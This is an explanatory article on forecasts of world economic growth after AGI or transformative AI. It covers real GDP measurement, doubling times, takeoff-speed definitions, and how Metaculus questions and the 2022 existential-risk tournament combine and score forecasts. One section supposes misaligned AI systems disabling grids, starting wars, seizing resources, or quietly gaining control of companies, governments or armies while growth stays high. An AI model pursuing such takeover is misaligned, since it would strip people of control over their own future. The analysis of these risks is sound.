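# Forecasts of economic growth after transformative AI and the questions that separate takeoff speeds

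## Growth rates, transformative AI and takeoff speed

Economists, AI researchers and forecasters have published very different estimates of how fast the world economy would grow once AI can do most of the work that people do. Some estimate growth of about 3% a year, close to the current rate, while others estimate that output would double every year. They also disagree about takeoff speed, meaning how quickly the world would pass from AI of limited influence to AI of overwhelming influence. They often use growth figures as evidence about takeoff speed because governments already publish these figures and nobody has to agree on a test of what an AI system can do.

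### What real GDP measures

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the total value added by the production of goods and services in a country in a year. A baker's value added is the price of the bread minus the price of the flour, so the flour is not counted twice. Real GDP is GDP adjusted for changes in prices. Gross world product (GWP) is the sum of real GDP over all countries. Adding these figures requires a common unit, and Our World in Data's *Global GDP over the long run* (2026) uses the international dollar, a hypothetical currency that buys the same quantity of goods in every country and every year. Output per person is GWP divided by world population, so it stays the same if both grow at the same rate.

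Adjusting for price changes is simple for a single good. If its price halves and people spend as much on it as last year, they are buying twice as much, so its measured real output doubles. With many goods, the statistician also has to decide how much weight to give each one.

The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles American GDP, gives a simple example in BEA's *Estimating Methods* (2023). In year 1 people buy 10 apples at 20 cents and 30 oranges at 10 cents, for a total of $5. In year 2 they buy 20 apples at 25 cents and 20 oranges at 20 cents, for a total of $9. At year 1 prices the second basket would cost $6, so the quantity of fruit has grown 20%. At year 2 prices the first basket would have cost $8.50, so the quantity has grown only 5.9%. Neither year's prices are a better basis for the comparison, so BEA takes the geometric mean of the two results, √(1.200 × 1.059)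 = 1.127, or growth of 12.7%. It repeats the calculation for each pair of neighbouring years and multiplies the results together to produce a chained index.

BEA adopted chaining in 1996, largely because of computers. The older method valued every year's output at the prices of a single base year, so measured growth depended heavily on the year chosen. Karl Whelan (2000), in *A Guide to the Use of Chain Aggregated NIPA Data*, calculated that the US economy grew 4.5% in 1998 at 1995 prices, 18.8% at 1980 prices and 37.4% at 1970 prices. Computing power was extremely expensive in 1970, so the computers of 1998 had a very high value at 1970 prices.

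A chained index avoids such results by using only recent prices. Its growth rate is very nearly an average of the growth rates of all goods, each weighted by its current share of spending. If output of a good grows 20% in a year, it adds about two percentage points to GDP growth when the good takes 10% of spending, but only about 0.2 points when the good has become so cheap that it takes 1%. When a good's price halves, its share of spending rises if buyers more than double the quantity they purchase and falls if they less than double it.

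The AI industry already shows that output in one sector can grow much faster than GDP. Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, estimate that US spending on AI computing rose from $37 billion in 2023 to $219 billion in 2025. Over the same period, the price of running a model of fixed ability fell about 94% a year, so a dollar bought roughly 16 times as much each year as the year before. Combining spending and prices, they estimate that quality-adjusted AI output grew more than 2,000% a year. US GDP growth stayed moderate throughout, partly because firms buy most AI output to make other products, and GDP doesn't count such inputs separately. Statistical agencies also adjust for quality cautiously and treat even a 20–30% annual price fall as an outlier. Korinek and McKelvey acknowledge that the 2,000% figure relies on benchmark scores to define "fixed ability", and a better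 score need not be worth proportionately more to a buyer.

Phil Trammell, an economist at Stanford University, argued in a 2025 interview with the research group Epoch AI that real GDP "is not a quantity", because it combines a changing set of goods into a single number. He imagined an economy that produces only horses. Doubling the number of horses would double its GDP, and GDP could rise without limit in this way, but no number of horses would give their owners what a middle-class American enjoys today. The objection is strongest over long periods in which many new goods appear, which is the situation that forecasts about advanced AI describe. GDP is still a useful statistic, but the same growth rate can accompany very different changes in how people live.

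### Doubling times and the historical record

Small differences in annual growth compound into large differences in output, so many forecasters use doubling times instead of growth rates. If output grows at a constant annual rate g, it doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years, where ln is the natural logarithm and g is a fraction (0.03 for 3%).

| Growth a year | Years to double | Output after ten years, if it starts at 1 |
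|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 28 | 1.3 |
| 4.7% | 15 | 1.6 |
| 10% | 7.3 | 2.6 |
| 18.9% | 4 | 5.6 |
| 30% | 2.6 | 13.8 |
| 100% | 1 | 1,024 |

The International Monetary Fund expects the world economy to grow 3.1% in 2026, according to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). At that rate, output would double in about 23 years.

This is fast by the standards of the last three centuries. The economic historian Angus Maddison compiled estimates of world population and output in *The World Economy, 1–2001 AD* (2003). The growth rates below are his or are calculated from his totals.

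| Period | World output, growth a year | Years to double | Population, growth a year | Output per person, growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1700–1820 | 0.52% | 133 | 0.46% | 0.07% |
| 1820–1870 | 0.93% | 75 | 0.40% | 0.53% |
| 1870–1913 | 2.11% | 33 | 0.80% | 1.30% |
| 1913–1950 | 1.82% | 38 | 0.93% | 0.88% |
| 1950–1973 | 4.90% | 14 | 1.93% | 2.91% |
| 1973–2001 | 3.05% | 23 | 1.62% | 1.41% |

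In the eighteenth century, nearly all economic growth came from population growth. Output per person began to rise appreciably only after 1820. The world economy's fastest recorded growth was 4.9% a year, in the quarter-century after the Second World War. Some countries have grown faster, including Japan at 9.3% a year between 1950 and 1973 and China at 6.7% a year between 1973 and 2001, both largely by adopting methods that richer countries already used. The earliest row is less reliable than the others because, as Maddison warned, documentation before 1820 is weaker and "the element of conjecture bigger".

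### AGI, transformative AI and explosive growth

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI able to do nearly all the cognitive work that people do. The exact definition varies between forecast questions, and the differences can matter a good deal. Tom Davidson's report on takeoff speeds for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking foundation now called Coefficient Giving, gives one of the more careful definitions. Davidson counts as cognitive any part of a job that somebody could do remotely or that the brain does. This includes a plumber's interpretation of what he sees under the sink, but not his handling of the pipe. Davidson defines AGI as AI that could "readily" perform about 100% of such tasks as well as a human professional. "Readily" means that organisations would find it profitable to adapt their work to the AI, and could do so within a year if they made it a priority. Because the definition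 concerns what AI could do, an economy might have AGI in this sense and still employ people in most of its current jobs.

Transformative AI, by contrast, is AI whose effect on the world is at least as large as that of the Industrial Revolution. Holden Karnofsky introduced the term at the same foundation in 2016. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, he wrote that he wanted a more inclusive term than "AGI" or "superintelligence" (AI that far surpasses people). The definition doesn't specify what kind of AI would have this effect. A collection of narrow systems that sped up science enough would qualify, even if none of them resembled a human mind.

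Transformative AI is compared to the Industrial Revolution because that was the largest change in living conditions in recorded history. The agricultural revolution may have mattered as much, but most of it happened before anyone kept records. Luke Muehlhauser, also at the foundation, charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being over the centuries, and the change that followed the Industrial Revolution was much larger than those around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* (2019), Muehlhauser corrected the many readers who had taken the term to mean a "fourth industrial revolution", a phrase that usually refers to something far smaller.

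Ajeya Cotra put a number on the comparison in a draft report on AI timelines, which the user nostramus quotes in a question on the forecasting platform Metaculus. She reasoned that world growth rose from about 0.1% a year before 1700 to about 1% after 1850, a tenfold acceleration. The same acceleration from today's 2–3% would give growth of 20–30% a year, and the world economy would more than double within four years. The historical multiple is rough and depends on the periods compared. On Maddison's figures, growth rose six or seven times, from 0.32% a year between 1500 and 1820 to 2.11% between 1870 and 1913.

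Under Cotra's definition, software is transformative if it could bring about such growth when used everywhere it would be profitable. If laws, habits or a shortage of equipment kept it out of most workplaces, it would still be transformative, even if measured growth stayed near 3%.

Explosive growth usually means economic growth of about 30% a year or more, roughly ten times the present rate. The term refers only to the growth rate, not its cause. Transformative AI might or might not produce explosive growth, so a forecaster can consistently expect AGI within a few years and doubt that explosive growth will follow.

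### Takeoff in capabilities and takeoff in impact

AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* describes takeoff as AI going "from being a small source of influence in the world to an overwhelming one". The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* popularized the idea, called a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days. These labels are of little use without a defined start and end. Bostrom measured from human-level AI to superintelligence. Others use economic growth instead. Paul Christiano, for example, proposed calling a takeoff slow if world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one.

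Davidson considered two ways to measure takeoff speed. The first uses economic growth, for instance the number of years between GDP growing at 5% and GDP growing at 30%. This measures impact takeoff, the speed at which AI's effects on the world increase. The second is the time between AI being able to readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and 100% of them, with tasks weighted by their economic value in 2020. This measures capability takeoff, the speed at which AI's abilities increase, though Davidson's version also requires enough computing power to run all the copies needed.

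AI's capabilities and its effect on GDP are connected. Davidson took world GDP to be about $100 trillion, with half of it going to human labour, so AI able to do a fifth of that labour could add roughly $10 trillion a year if firms deployed it wherever it was profitable. Davidson used the capability measure for the main results because bottlenecks might make GDP respond little, or much later, even if AI's abilities grew explosively. A bottleneck is a task or input that stays scarce and limits output however cheap everything else becomes.

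Trammell gave Epoch AI an everyday example of such a gap, which he got from Pamela Mishkin of OpenAI. Mishkin had to explain something to him in an email and then discuss it with him on a call. An AI could have written the email, perhaps better and faster, but she would then have had to study its wording before the call, so it was quicker to write the email herself. In a count of automatable tasks, half of her job would have been automatable, but AI would not have increased her output until it could also take the call, when the gain would have come all at once.

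### What kind of number a forecast is

A driver might say that the trip to the airport takes 40 minutes. Suppose it takes between 30 and 50 minutes on ordinary days, with 40 in the middle, but on one day in ten an accident closes the motorway and it takes between 90 and 110, with 100 in the middle.

The median is the value that the outcome is equally likely to be above or below. Over all days it is a little above 40 minutes, and it would hardly change if closures lasted twice as long. Quantiles generalise the median to other probabilities. The 95% quantile here is 100 minutes, meaning that the trip will take less than that on 95 days in 100, which is useful for a careful traveller to know. The mean is 46 minutes, which is useful for budgeting fuel over a year, even though trips of about that length may not be typical.

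All three numbers are unconditional forecasts because they average over everything the driver thinks could happen, including closures. "If the motorway is closed, about 100 minutes" is a conditional forecast, which applies only if a stated event occurs and does not indicate how likely that event is.

In simulations of Davidson's model, the capability takeoff has a median length of 2.9 years, with a 10% quantile of 0.8 years and a 90% quantile of 12.5 years. These figures are conditional on AI being able to automate all cognitive tasks by 2100 and are not estimates of how likely that is. Davidson's personal estimates, which allow for delays and sudden jumps that the model leaves out, have a similar median of about 3 years but a wider range of 0.3 to 20 years.

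A forecast that the world economy will grow "9% a year after AGI" doesn't make clear what the forecaster expects to happen. At that rate, output would double every eight years, and the whole world would match Japan's post-war pace. If the 9% is a median, the forecaster thinks faster and slower growth are equally likely. If it is a mean, it could come from a three-in-four chance that growth stays at 3% and a one-in-four chance that it reaches 27%, in which case the forecaster does not expect 9% under either outcome. The forecast is also conditional only on AGI, so it combines all the possibilities for what might follow, including whether firms and governments put the AI to use and whether people remain in control of it.

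## Different futures behind the same growth forecast

The 9% figure is close to a real forecast. By June 2025, 32 people had answered Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, what will be the world's real average annual GDP growth?* (2024), and their combined forecast had a median of 9.45%. They gave a 25% chance of growth below 3.9% and a 25% chance of growth above 23.3%. They also gave a 3.1% chance of growth below −5% and a 2.5% chance of growth above 100%.

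The median was similar, at 9.27%, when Metaculus had answers from only 25 people. By October 2026, when the question had 35 forecasters and three comments, it had fallen to 7.41%. The upper quartile, which growth has a one-in-four chance of exceeding, fell much further, from 23.3% to 11.6%. A few people can cause a change this large in such a small group, because Metaculus uses a median that gives recent forecasts more weight.

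The question's title could refer to either average growth over the five years after AGI or growth in the fifth year alone. If growth stays at 3% for four years and then jumps to 25% in the fifth, the five-year average is 7.1%.

Readers can also infer little about the shape of the forecast from its median and quartiles. Metaculus lets forecasters combine several weighted probability curves, so someone who expects growth of either 3% or 30% can enter two separate peaks. The June 2025 figures would fit a single broad peak, since the median was about 2.4 times the lower quartile and the upper quartile was about 2.5 times the median, roughly as in a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. But several peaks could produce the same figures, and so could a group split evenly between people confident of slow growth and people confident of fast growth.

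In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) attribute much of the disagreement among published growth estimates to whether forecasters expect AGI. AI researchers expect it, while most economists do not, and the low estimates consider only the abilities of recent models such as GPT-4. The Metaculus question removes this disagreement by assuming AGI, yet in June 2025 the middle half of the forecast still ran from 3.9% to 23.3%. Most of that spread presumably reflects different views about what would happen after AGI arrives.

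Some publications show the possible futures as separate lines on a chart. *Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time* (Wynne and Derr, 2025), written for the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, extended a chart of output per person since 1870 with scenarios up to 2050. According to Moneywise's *Viral Dallas Fed chart shows 3 possible AI futures*, one line shoots upward towards an economy without scarcity, another falls to zero under the label "extinction", and a middle path adds about 0.3 percentage points to annual productivity growth. O'Neill and colleagues drew five such lines for world output per person, using the growth rates that earlier studies implied. Their chart doesn't show how likely each future is, and the Metaculus forecast gives probabilities without distinguishing between futures.

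### Delay, lasting growth, a short burst or a chosen slowdown

In a delayed-growth future, AGI exists but output accelerates only years or decades later. Suppose an AI system can diagnose patients as well as a doctor. A hospital may still need a regulator's approval, an insurer willing to cover mistakes, and patient records in a form the system can read. It may also need more scanners and nurses before faster diagnosis leads to more treatment. The hospital's output hardly changes until it has these.

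In *Will AI Investments Pay Off?*, an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, Wells (2026) quotes the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson: "We're creating the potential to have massive productivity gains". The word "potential" leaves the timing open. Wells also cites a Deutsche Bank estimate that capital spending on data centres alone may reach $4 trillion by 2030. Statisticians count a new data centre as investment when a company builds it, so GDP can grow faster during a construction boom even if the AI inside the data centres has not yet made any other business more productive.

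People who talk about explosive growth usually have sustained high growth in mind, but less extreme versions are also possible. The research organisation RAND compared a "Tool World", where AI only assists people, with an "Agent World", where autonomous AI can completely replace workers. In its simulations, annual GDP growth was 3.8 percentage points higher on average in Agent World, with a median difference of 2.6 points. The average is higher than the median because some simulations produced much larger differences.

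RAND's Agent World assumes that developers make advanced AI safe and aligned and that firms deploy it successfully. RAND therefore describes its result as an upper bound on the economic benefits, and notes that nobody has yet shown such systems to be possible. The 3.8 points are an estimate for one favourable future, so they are not comparable with the Metaculus median, which takes both favourable and unfavourable futures into account.

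Growth could also rise briefly and then return to its old rate. If AI lets firms do their existing work with far fewer people, output might jump once before land, energy or people's limited interest in buying more of the same goods held it back. A one-off gain of about a third, spread over five years on top of ordinary growth of 3%, produces average growth of 9% a year over that period. If growth then returns to 3%, output after 20 years is 2.4 times its starting level. If growth is 9% throughout, the average over the first five years is the same, but output after 20 years is 5.6 times its starting level.

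Finally, governments might hold growth down on purpose. O'Neill and colleagues argue that they should, because AI developed in an economy built around endless growth will be trained to pursue it too, and because efficiency gains would be too small to offset the environmental damage from explosive growth. They propose capping resource use, owning AI in common, and favouring AI tools over AI that acts on its own. Other people might favour a slowdown only until researchers know how to control advanced AI. In either case, measured growth could stay near 3% even though the technology for faster growth existed.

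Over five years, a deliberate slowdown could produce the same GDP figures as delayed growth, but the cause would matter afterwards. A government can lift a cap in a day, while a shortage of power stations takes years to fix. A government that had imposed the cap for safety would also have used the time differently from one that was waiting for firms to adopt the technology.

### Three ways misaligned AI could affect measured growth

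Misaligned AI is AI that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. It might show up in the statistics as a disaster, as many people assume. AI systems could disable power grids, start or escalate a war, or take resources that people need to live. If output fell 20% a year for five years, the economy would shrink to about a third of its original size. If humans went extinct, total output would be zero by the usual definition, since GDP counts goods that people consume or invest, and output per person would be undefined.

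Machines could also produce much that GDP leaves out. Anton Korinek describes this possibility in *Comments on GWP Growth*, his review of a draft of Tom Davidson's earlier report on explosive growth. GDP counts final goods, meaning what people consume and the capital goods that help produce it. Korinek explains that a server farm counts as a capital good, but the electricity and maintenance an AI system uses while running on it are intermediate goods, like a baker's flour, and add nothing to GDP by themselves. If the AI bids up the price of energy, real GDP as people experience it could even fall.

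Korinek imagined two trading islands. People on one island sell oil to AIs on the other, whose technology becomes twice as good every year. The AIs sell them remarkable services in return, but these are only a small part of what people buy, and people pay more for energy each year. Human GDP therefore grows modestly, while a GDP measure the AIs compiled for themselves would almost double every year. Korinek called an AI takeoff with relative stagnation in human GDP "one of the central scenarios for me personally".

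Uncounted output does not by itself indicate misalignment, since the people on Korinek's island benefit from the trade. They would be harmed if the AIs stopped trading and took the oil. It is also unclear how much output would go uncounted. If AI companies reinvested most of their income in new data centres and robots, and reported it, national accountants would record the spending as investment and GDP would rise quickly. Machine output would stay out of GDP mainly if it consisted of services that machines used up in serving other machines, or if nobody reported it. People who bet on growth have to decide how to treat such output before they agree on terms.

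Forecasts of output per person also depend on who counts as a person. Metaculus has two questions on world output per person five years after AGI, one counting only biological humans and the other also counting "digital humans", meaning people who exist as software. In October 2026 the median forecast was $25,700 for the first and $23,800 for the second, though fewer than 20 people had answered either question.

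Growth could also stay high while people lose control. An AI system with almost any large goal would find factories, power stations and computer chips useful, and running successful companies might be the easiest way to get them. Those companies would sell goods to people, pay dividends and file accounts. Statistical agencies would correctly report rapid growth, and many people would become richer. Meanwhile, AI systems would make more and more of the important decisions, until people could no longer reverse them. GDP measures output, so it would not show who was making those decisions.

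The loss of control might even come before growth accelerates. An AI system might need the trust of only a few hundred people to gain lasting influence over a government or an army, while firms would have to build and equip a great many workplaces to raise world output by half. How likely this order is depends on which abilities AI systems acquire first. If AI can do most ordinary work long before it can outmanoeuvre governments, growth would come first and could serve as a warning.

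Measured growth in these misaligned futures could therefore be strongly negative, close to zero or very high. A forecaster who became more worried about misaligned AI might lower or raise their growth forecast, depending on which outcome they thought most likely.

### A mixture with a mean of 9%

The following numbers are hypothetical. They represent the views of a forecaster who thinks one of four futures will follow AGI, each with constant growth.

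| Future | Probability | Growth a year | Contribution to the mean, in points | Output after five years, if it starts at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed growth | 45% | 4% | 1.80 | 1.22 |
| Sustained high growth | 30% | 30% | 9.00 | 3.71 |
| Machine output that statistics do not count | 15% | 1% | 0.15 | 1.05 |
| Economic collapse | 10% | −20% | −2.00 | 0.33 |

The contributions add up to a mean of 8.95%. The median is 4%, because growth has a 25% chance of being 1% or less and a 45% chance of being exactly 4%. None of the four futures has growth between 5% and 29%, so none matches the mean.

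The Metaculus forecasters' figure of 9.45% is a median, so it can't have come from this mixture. But a median can also fall at a growth rate that nobody expects. If half the probability lies close to 4% and the other half close to 30%, the median is somewhere in between, and shifting a few percentage points of probability from one half to the other moves it close to 4% or close to 30%.

The median also hides large changes in risk. Suppose the forecaster moves ten percentage points of probability from sustained high growth to collapse, which doubles the chance of collapse to 20%. The mean drops from about 9% to about 4%, but the median stays at 4%.

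Even the full distribution of growth rates, however detailed, doesn't determine the chance of a bad outcome from misaligned AI. Suppose people lose control to AI systems in a third of the sustained-growth futures. The total chance of a bad outcome, counting the uncounted-output future as one, then rises from 25% to 35%, but every number in the table stays the same.

A forecaster who is confident that growth will be 9% has about the same mean growth forecast as this one but expects less output. At a steady 9%, output after five years is 1.54 times its starting level. The average over the four futures is 1.85 times, because compounding gives the high-growth future much more influence on average output than on the average growth rate.

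They would also give a government different advice. Take a country whose public debt equals one year's output and stays the same in real terms for ten years. At 9% growth, the debt shrinks to 42% of annual output, so the confident forecaster could reasonably advise against cutting pensions or raising taxes to reduce it. In the mixture, the debt shrinks to 7% of annual output under sustained high growth, but only to 68% under delayed growth and 91% in the uncounted-output future. After a collapse, it would be more than nine times annual output, and the government might no longer be able to collect taxes.

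The economist Arnold Kling had described the favourable case two decades earlier. He wrote that if output per person in 2025 were more than five times its level when he wrote, the United States would pay off its debts as easily as a lottery winner pays off a car loan, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. By the foundation's figures, real output per person instead rose from about $44,000 in 2005 to about $70,000, or 1.6 times the 2005 level. Kling's statement was conditional, so the outcome does not refute it, but a government that had planned on such growth would have been badly short of money.

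Someone who believes the mixture would prefer policies that suit more than one future. A government might pass a law now that increases payments to the public only if the share of income going to wages falls below a set level. It would also spend money on preventing the collapse, since turning that 10% chance of collapse into delayed growth would add 2.4 percentage points to mean growth, before counting the lives saved. A forecaster who is confident of 9% growth expects no collapse and so would see no reason to spend that money. And if much of the machine economy might go uncounted in GDP, a finance ministry would want to be able to tax computing power or energy use as well as wages.

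### How the five-year window affects the answer

When a forecast covers only the five years after AGI, a disagreement about timing can look like a disagreement about the size of AI's effects. If growth stays at 3% for all five years and then rises to 30%, the five-year average is 3%. If growth rises to 30% at the start of the fourth year instead, the average is about 13%. Two people might agree that growth will eventually reach 30% and still give very different forecasts because they disagree about how quickly firms will adopt AI.

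On a related Metaculus question, forecasters estimated that it would take 3.35 years after AGI for world output to first exceed its previous record by 25%. That is within the five-year window, but two more years of delay would put the acceleration outside it.

The window also depends on when AGI arrives, and therefore on how AGI is defined. The best-known AGI question on Metaculus, which Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* reproduces, sets several tests for a single system. It must pass a two-hour conversation with judges trying to expose it as an AI, assemble a complicated model car with suitable robotic equipment, and average at least 90% on a large set of exam questions. The conversation and car tests each require only one successful demonstration. A very expensive system could pass in a laboratory long before any company found it profitable to use. Davidson's definition of AGI requires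 that organisations could profitably adapt their work to the AI within a year. Under that definition, the five years would start later and would probably include more growth.

The growth question's resolution date, 1 January 2036, is a further limit, because five full years will have passed by then only if AGI arrives before 2031. In October 2026, the median forecast date for the first general AI system was 8 November 2030, with an upper quartile in October 2036. Unless Metaculus moves the resolution date, there is close to an even chance that the five years will not have passed by then.

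### Questions that nobody survives to settle

The growth question is one of 33 in Metaculus' *Five Years After AGI* (2024). Unless they state otherwise, the questions assume that AGI does not cause human extinction, so forecasters who follow this rule leave extinction out of their forecasts, however likely they think it is. The Metaculus employee who announced the series in *'Five Years After AGI' Focus Week happening over at Metaculus* put the chance of doom at around 60% but thought it worth planning for the case in which humanity survives. If "doom" here means extinction soon after AGI, this person's growth forecast would apply only to the remaining cases, which have a probability of roughly 40%.

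Suppose that the collapse in the illustration above is an extinction. If the forecaster excludes it and scales up the other probabilities to total 100%, mean growth rises from about 9% to about 12%, while the median stays at 4%. A growth forecast can therefore rise merely because it excludes the worst outcomes, and a reader who forgets the exclusion will think the outlook has improved.

Scoring creates a similar problem even without an explicit rule. Metaculus scores forecasts for accuracy after a question resolves, so nobody receives a score if everyone is dead. Forecasters who care only about their scores have an incentive to answer every question as if humanity will survive. On Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?*, their best answer is as close to 0% as the site allows, whatever they believe.

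In October 2024 the median answer to that question was 1.0% and the mean was 13.2%, from 70 forecasters. If half of them answered 1% or less, the others must have averaged at least 25%. Many forecasters evidently ignored the incentive and gave high numbers, which cannot be seen from the median alone. The low answers are harder to interpret, since a sincere sceptic and someone protecting a score would enter the same figure. The median for will_aldred's (2024) question was 2% a year later, with 142 forecasters, and 1% by October 2026, with 168.

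Disasters short of extinction can also go unscored. Under its rules, the platform resolves a question as "ambiguous", and doesn't score forecasts on it, if the available sources don't show what happened. A collapse bad enough to close the world's statistical agencies would probably have that result. Forecasters therefore have little reason to think carefully about the worst collapses, and the 3.1% probability they gave in June 2025 to growth below −5% is weak evidence of how likely such collapses are. The extinction rule doesn't exclude futures in which people survive but lose control, so the growth forecast still includes them.

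### The case for a single distribution

A forecaster might reply that one broad distribution better reflects what we know. Nobody has seen an economy with AGI, and assigning exact probabilities to four named cases may suggest knowledge that nobody has. Reality might fall between the cases or outside all of them. Korinek's advice on long-run growth was similar. He would give some weight to continued exponential growth, some to accelerating growth, and significant weight to the possibility that neither pattern holds. This leads to a wide distribution, and a forecaster can follow the advice without describing every way the familiar patterns might fail.

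For some decisions, a growth forecast is enough. A government might sell bonds whose payments rise with official GDP. To price them, an investor needs the probability of each growth rate and not just the median, because a small chance of 30% growth could add more to the bonds' value than all the ordinary outcomes together. The investor also needs the chance that the government will fail to pay, but doesn't need to know whether low growth comes from regulation, slow adoption or machine output that nobody counts.

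Other decisions depend on the reason for the growth rate. A power company that expects 1% growth should build few new plants if it thinks regulators have restricted AI, but as many as it can if it thinks the statistics omit a huge machine economy. Forecasters could supply some of this information by explaining their numbers. The announcement of the Metaculus series recommended examining the reasoning behind long-range forecasts before giving them much weight. It also reported that grantmakers and policymakers often wished for more comments, but the growth question had only three after more than two years.

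## Forecasting platforms and tournaments

Several other Metaculus questions cover growth after AGI, with different wording and often more forecasters. A 2022 tournament also included a growth question and encouraged forecasters to write out their reasons.

### How a platform combines forecasts

Anyone can sign up and enter a forecast on Metaculus, according to its *Less Noise, More Truth*. A forecast on a yes-or-no question is a single probability instead of a curve. The platform publishes a weighted median that counts only each person's latest forecast. It leaves out bots by default, and it hides the median when a question first opens so that the earliest forecasts don't influence later ones.

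On Metaculus, a small crowd's combined forecast can change just because some people stop visiting the site. By default, the platform automatically withdraws any forecast that has stood for 10% of the question's lifetime, unless the forecaster renews it. On a question that is open for 41 years, this happens after about four years. Metaculus gives an example in which three forecasters answer 80%, 60% and 20%, and the combined forecast is 60%. If the second forecaster withdraws, it drops to 50%.

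Metaculus scores forecasters on a logarithmic scale. One of its main scores for a yes-or-no question is 100 × (log₂ p + 1), where p is the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. A forecast of 50% earns nothing, and a confident mistake loses far more points than a confident success earns. Forecasters do best on average by entering the probability they believe. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of a forecaster who believes an event is 80% likely. Entering 80% earns 68 points if the event happens and loses 132 if it doesn't, for an average of +28. Entering 90% earns 85 or loses 232, for an average of +21.

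Apart from the problem of extinction, this remains true when a question runs for decades, but the reward for careful work shrinks. The platform averages a score over the question's whole scheduled life and counts the time after an early resolution as zero. Take a question that opened in January 2020 and closes in April 2061. Suppose a forecaster holds an answer of 90% from the start of 2027 until the question resolves as yes at the start of 2036. The forecaster earns about 19 points. The same answer, held throughout a one-month question, would have earned 85.

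Forecasters also get little practice at such questions. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) considers forecasting tournaments poorly suited to existential risk, partly because feedback on accuracy comes so slowly. The good record of crowds comes mainly from questions that resolve sooner. On questions that resolved in 2021, the Metaculus community had a mean squared error of 0.108, compared with 0.25 for always answering 50%. The blogger niplav, who analysed forecasts from Metaculus and PredictionBook, a similar site, knew of no large dataset of resolved forecasts made more than ten years ahead.

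### Which futures the Metaculus questions separate

| Question, in brief | Median | Middle half of the forecast | Forecasters | Date of the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will world output grow at least 30% in any of the 15 years after human-level AI? | 58% chance | | 174 | October 2025 |
| How many years after AGI will world output first be 25% above every earlier year? | 3.35 years | −1.6 to 13.7 years (October 2025) | 69 | July 2026 |
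| When will world output first be 30% above every earlier year? | January 2055 | December 2035 to 2123 | 114 | October 2025 |
| What will world output be in the year of AGI? | $166 trillion | | 52 | October 2025 |
| What will output per biological human be five years after AGI? | $25,700 | $20,300 to $52,700 (February 2025) | under 20 | October 2026 |

Matthew Barnett's Metaculus question *If human-level artificial intelligence is developed, will World GDP grow* (2020) drew the largest of these crowds. In autumn 2024, it had 165 forecasters, with a median of 57% and a mean of 51.7%. A year later, it had 174 forecasters and a median of 58%.

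A yes requires only one year of 30% growth. It could come from lasting growth under human control, from a boom during which people lose control to AI systems, or from a single burst. Read literally, the title also covers recovery from a disaster. If world output fell from 100 to 60 and rose to 80 the next year, it would have grown 33% that year but still be a fifth below its old level. A no could mean that fast growth took longer than 15 years, that a bottleneck or a government prevented it, that growth figures left out machine output, or that the economy collapsed.

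The 15-year window in Barnett's question allows for a delay before fast growth, which the five-year growth question mostly excludes. In October 2025, forecasters on the five-year question gave a 25% chance of average growth above 19.2%. Those on Barnett's question gave a 58% chance of a year of 30% growth within 15 years. The two forecasts are consistent if the fast growth comes late or doesn't last.

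Metaculus' *How many years before (or after) AGI is developed* covers whether AGI or 25% world economic growth comes first, and by how many years. The median has hardly moved, from 3.43 years in autumn 2024 to 3.35 in July 2026. Positive numbers almost certainly mean that growth comes after AGI, though the title doesn't make this clear. Metaculus forecasters expect the first general AI system around the end of 2030, so if growth came 3.35 years before it, the world economy would have to grow 25% in 2027.

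On that reading, forecasters gave a one-in-four chance that 25% growth would come at least a year and a half before AGI. This could happen if narrower AI systems transformed the economy first, or if the AGI test included tasks that businesses don't need. Because output must exceed that of every earlier year by 25%, a recovery from a disaster would not count. The upper end of the forecast is harder to interpret, because someone who expects fast growth to take 40 years and someone who expects it never to come would both enter very high numbers. The upper tail therefore combines forecasts of delay, permanent limits and collapse.

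The table's third row gives 2055 as the median date for the first year of 30% growth, which looks inconsistent with AGI arriving around 2030 and 25% growth following about three years later. The answer to Barnett's question explains much of the gap. If only 58 of every 100 possible futures ever contain a year of 30% growth, the median is the date by which 50 of those 58 have had one. The median is therefore late because so many futures never have such a year, even if fast growth usually comes early when it comes at all. The estimate has also moved later, from March 2051 in autumn 2024.

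The questions on output per person had far fewer forecasters. In February 2025, Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, what will be world GDP per capita* (2024), which counts only biological humans, had 15 forecasters and a median of $28,300, with a 4.1% chance of more than $100,000. The median rose to $30,400 by August and fell to $25,700 by October 2026. A companion question that also counts digital humans had a median of $32,300 in September 2025. That median should have been no higher than the first, because dividing the same output among more people can only lower the result. By October 2026 it was no longer higher.

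Even so, the small crowds roughly agreed. In October 2025 the median forecast for Metaculus' *What will be the real world GDP* (2020), which concerns the year of AGI, was $166 trillion, or $20,000 per person for a population of about 8.3 billion. If both questions use the same kind of dollar, an increase to $30,400 per person in five years is growth of 8.7% a year, close to the 8.61% that forecasters on the five-year growth question expected for total output at the time.

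Counting only biological humans prevents a growing digital population from diluting the average, but the average doesn't show who receives the output. If AI systems owned nearly everything, output per human could be very high while most people were poor. Output per human could also rise in a catastrophe. If half of humanity died and output fell 40%, output per survivor would be 20% higher than before.

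### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters, who had a record of accurate short-run forecasts in earlier tournaments, and experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats and existential risk in general. Williams, in a later post for the institute, counts 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, while Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts.

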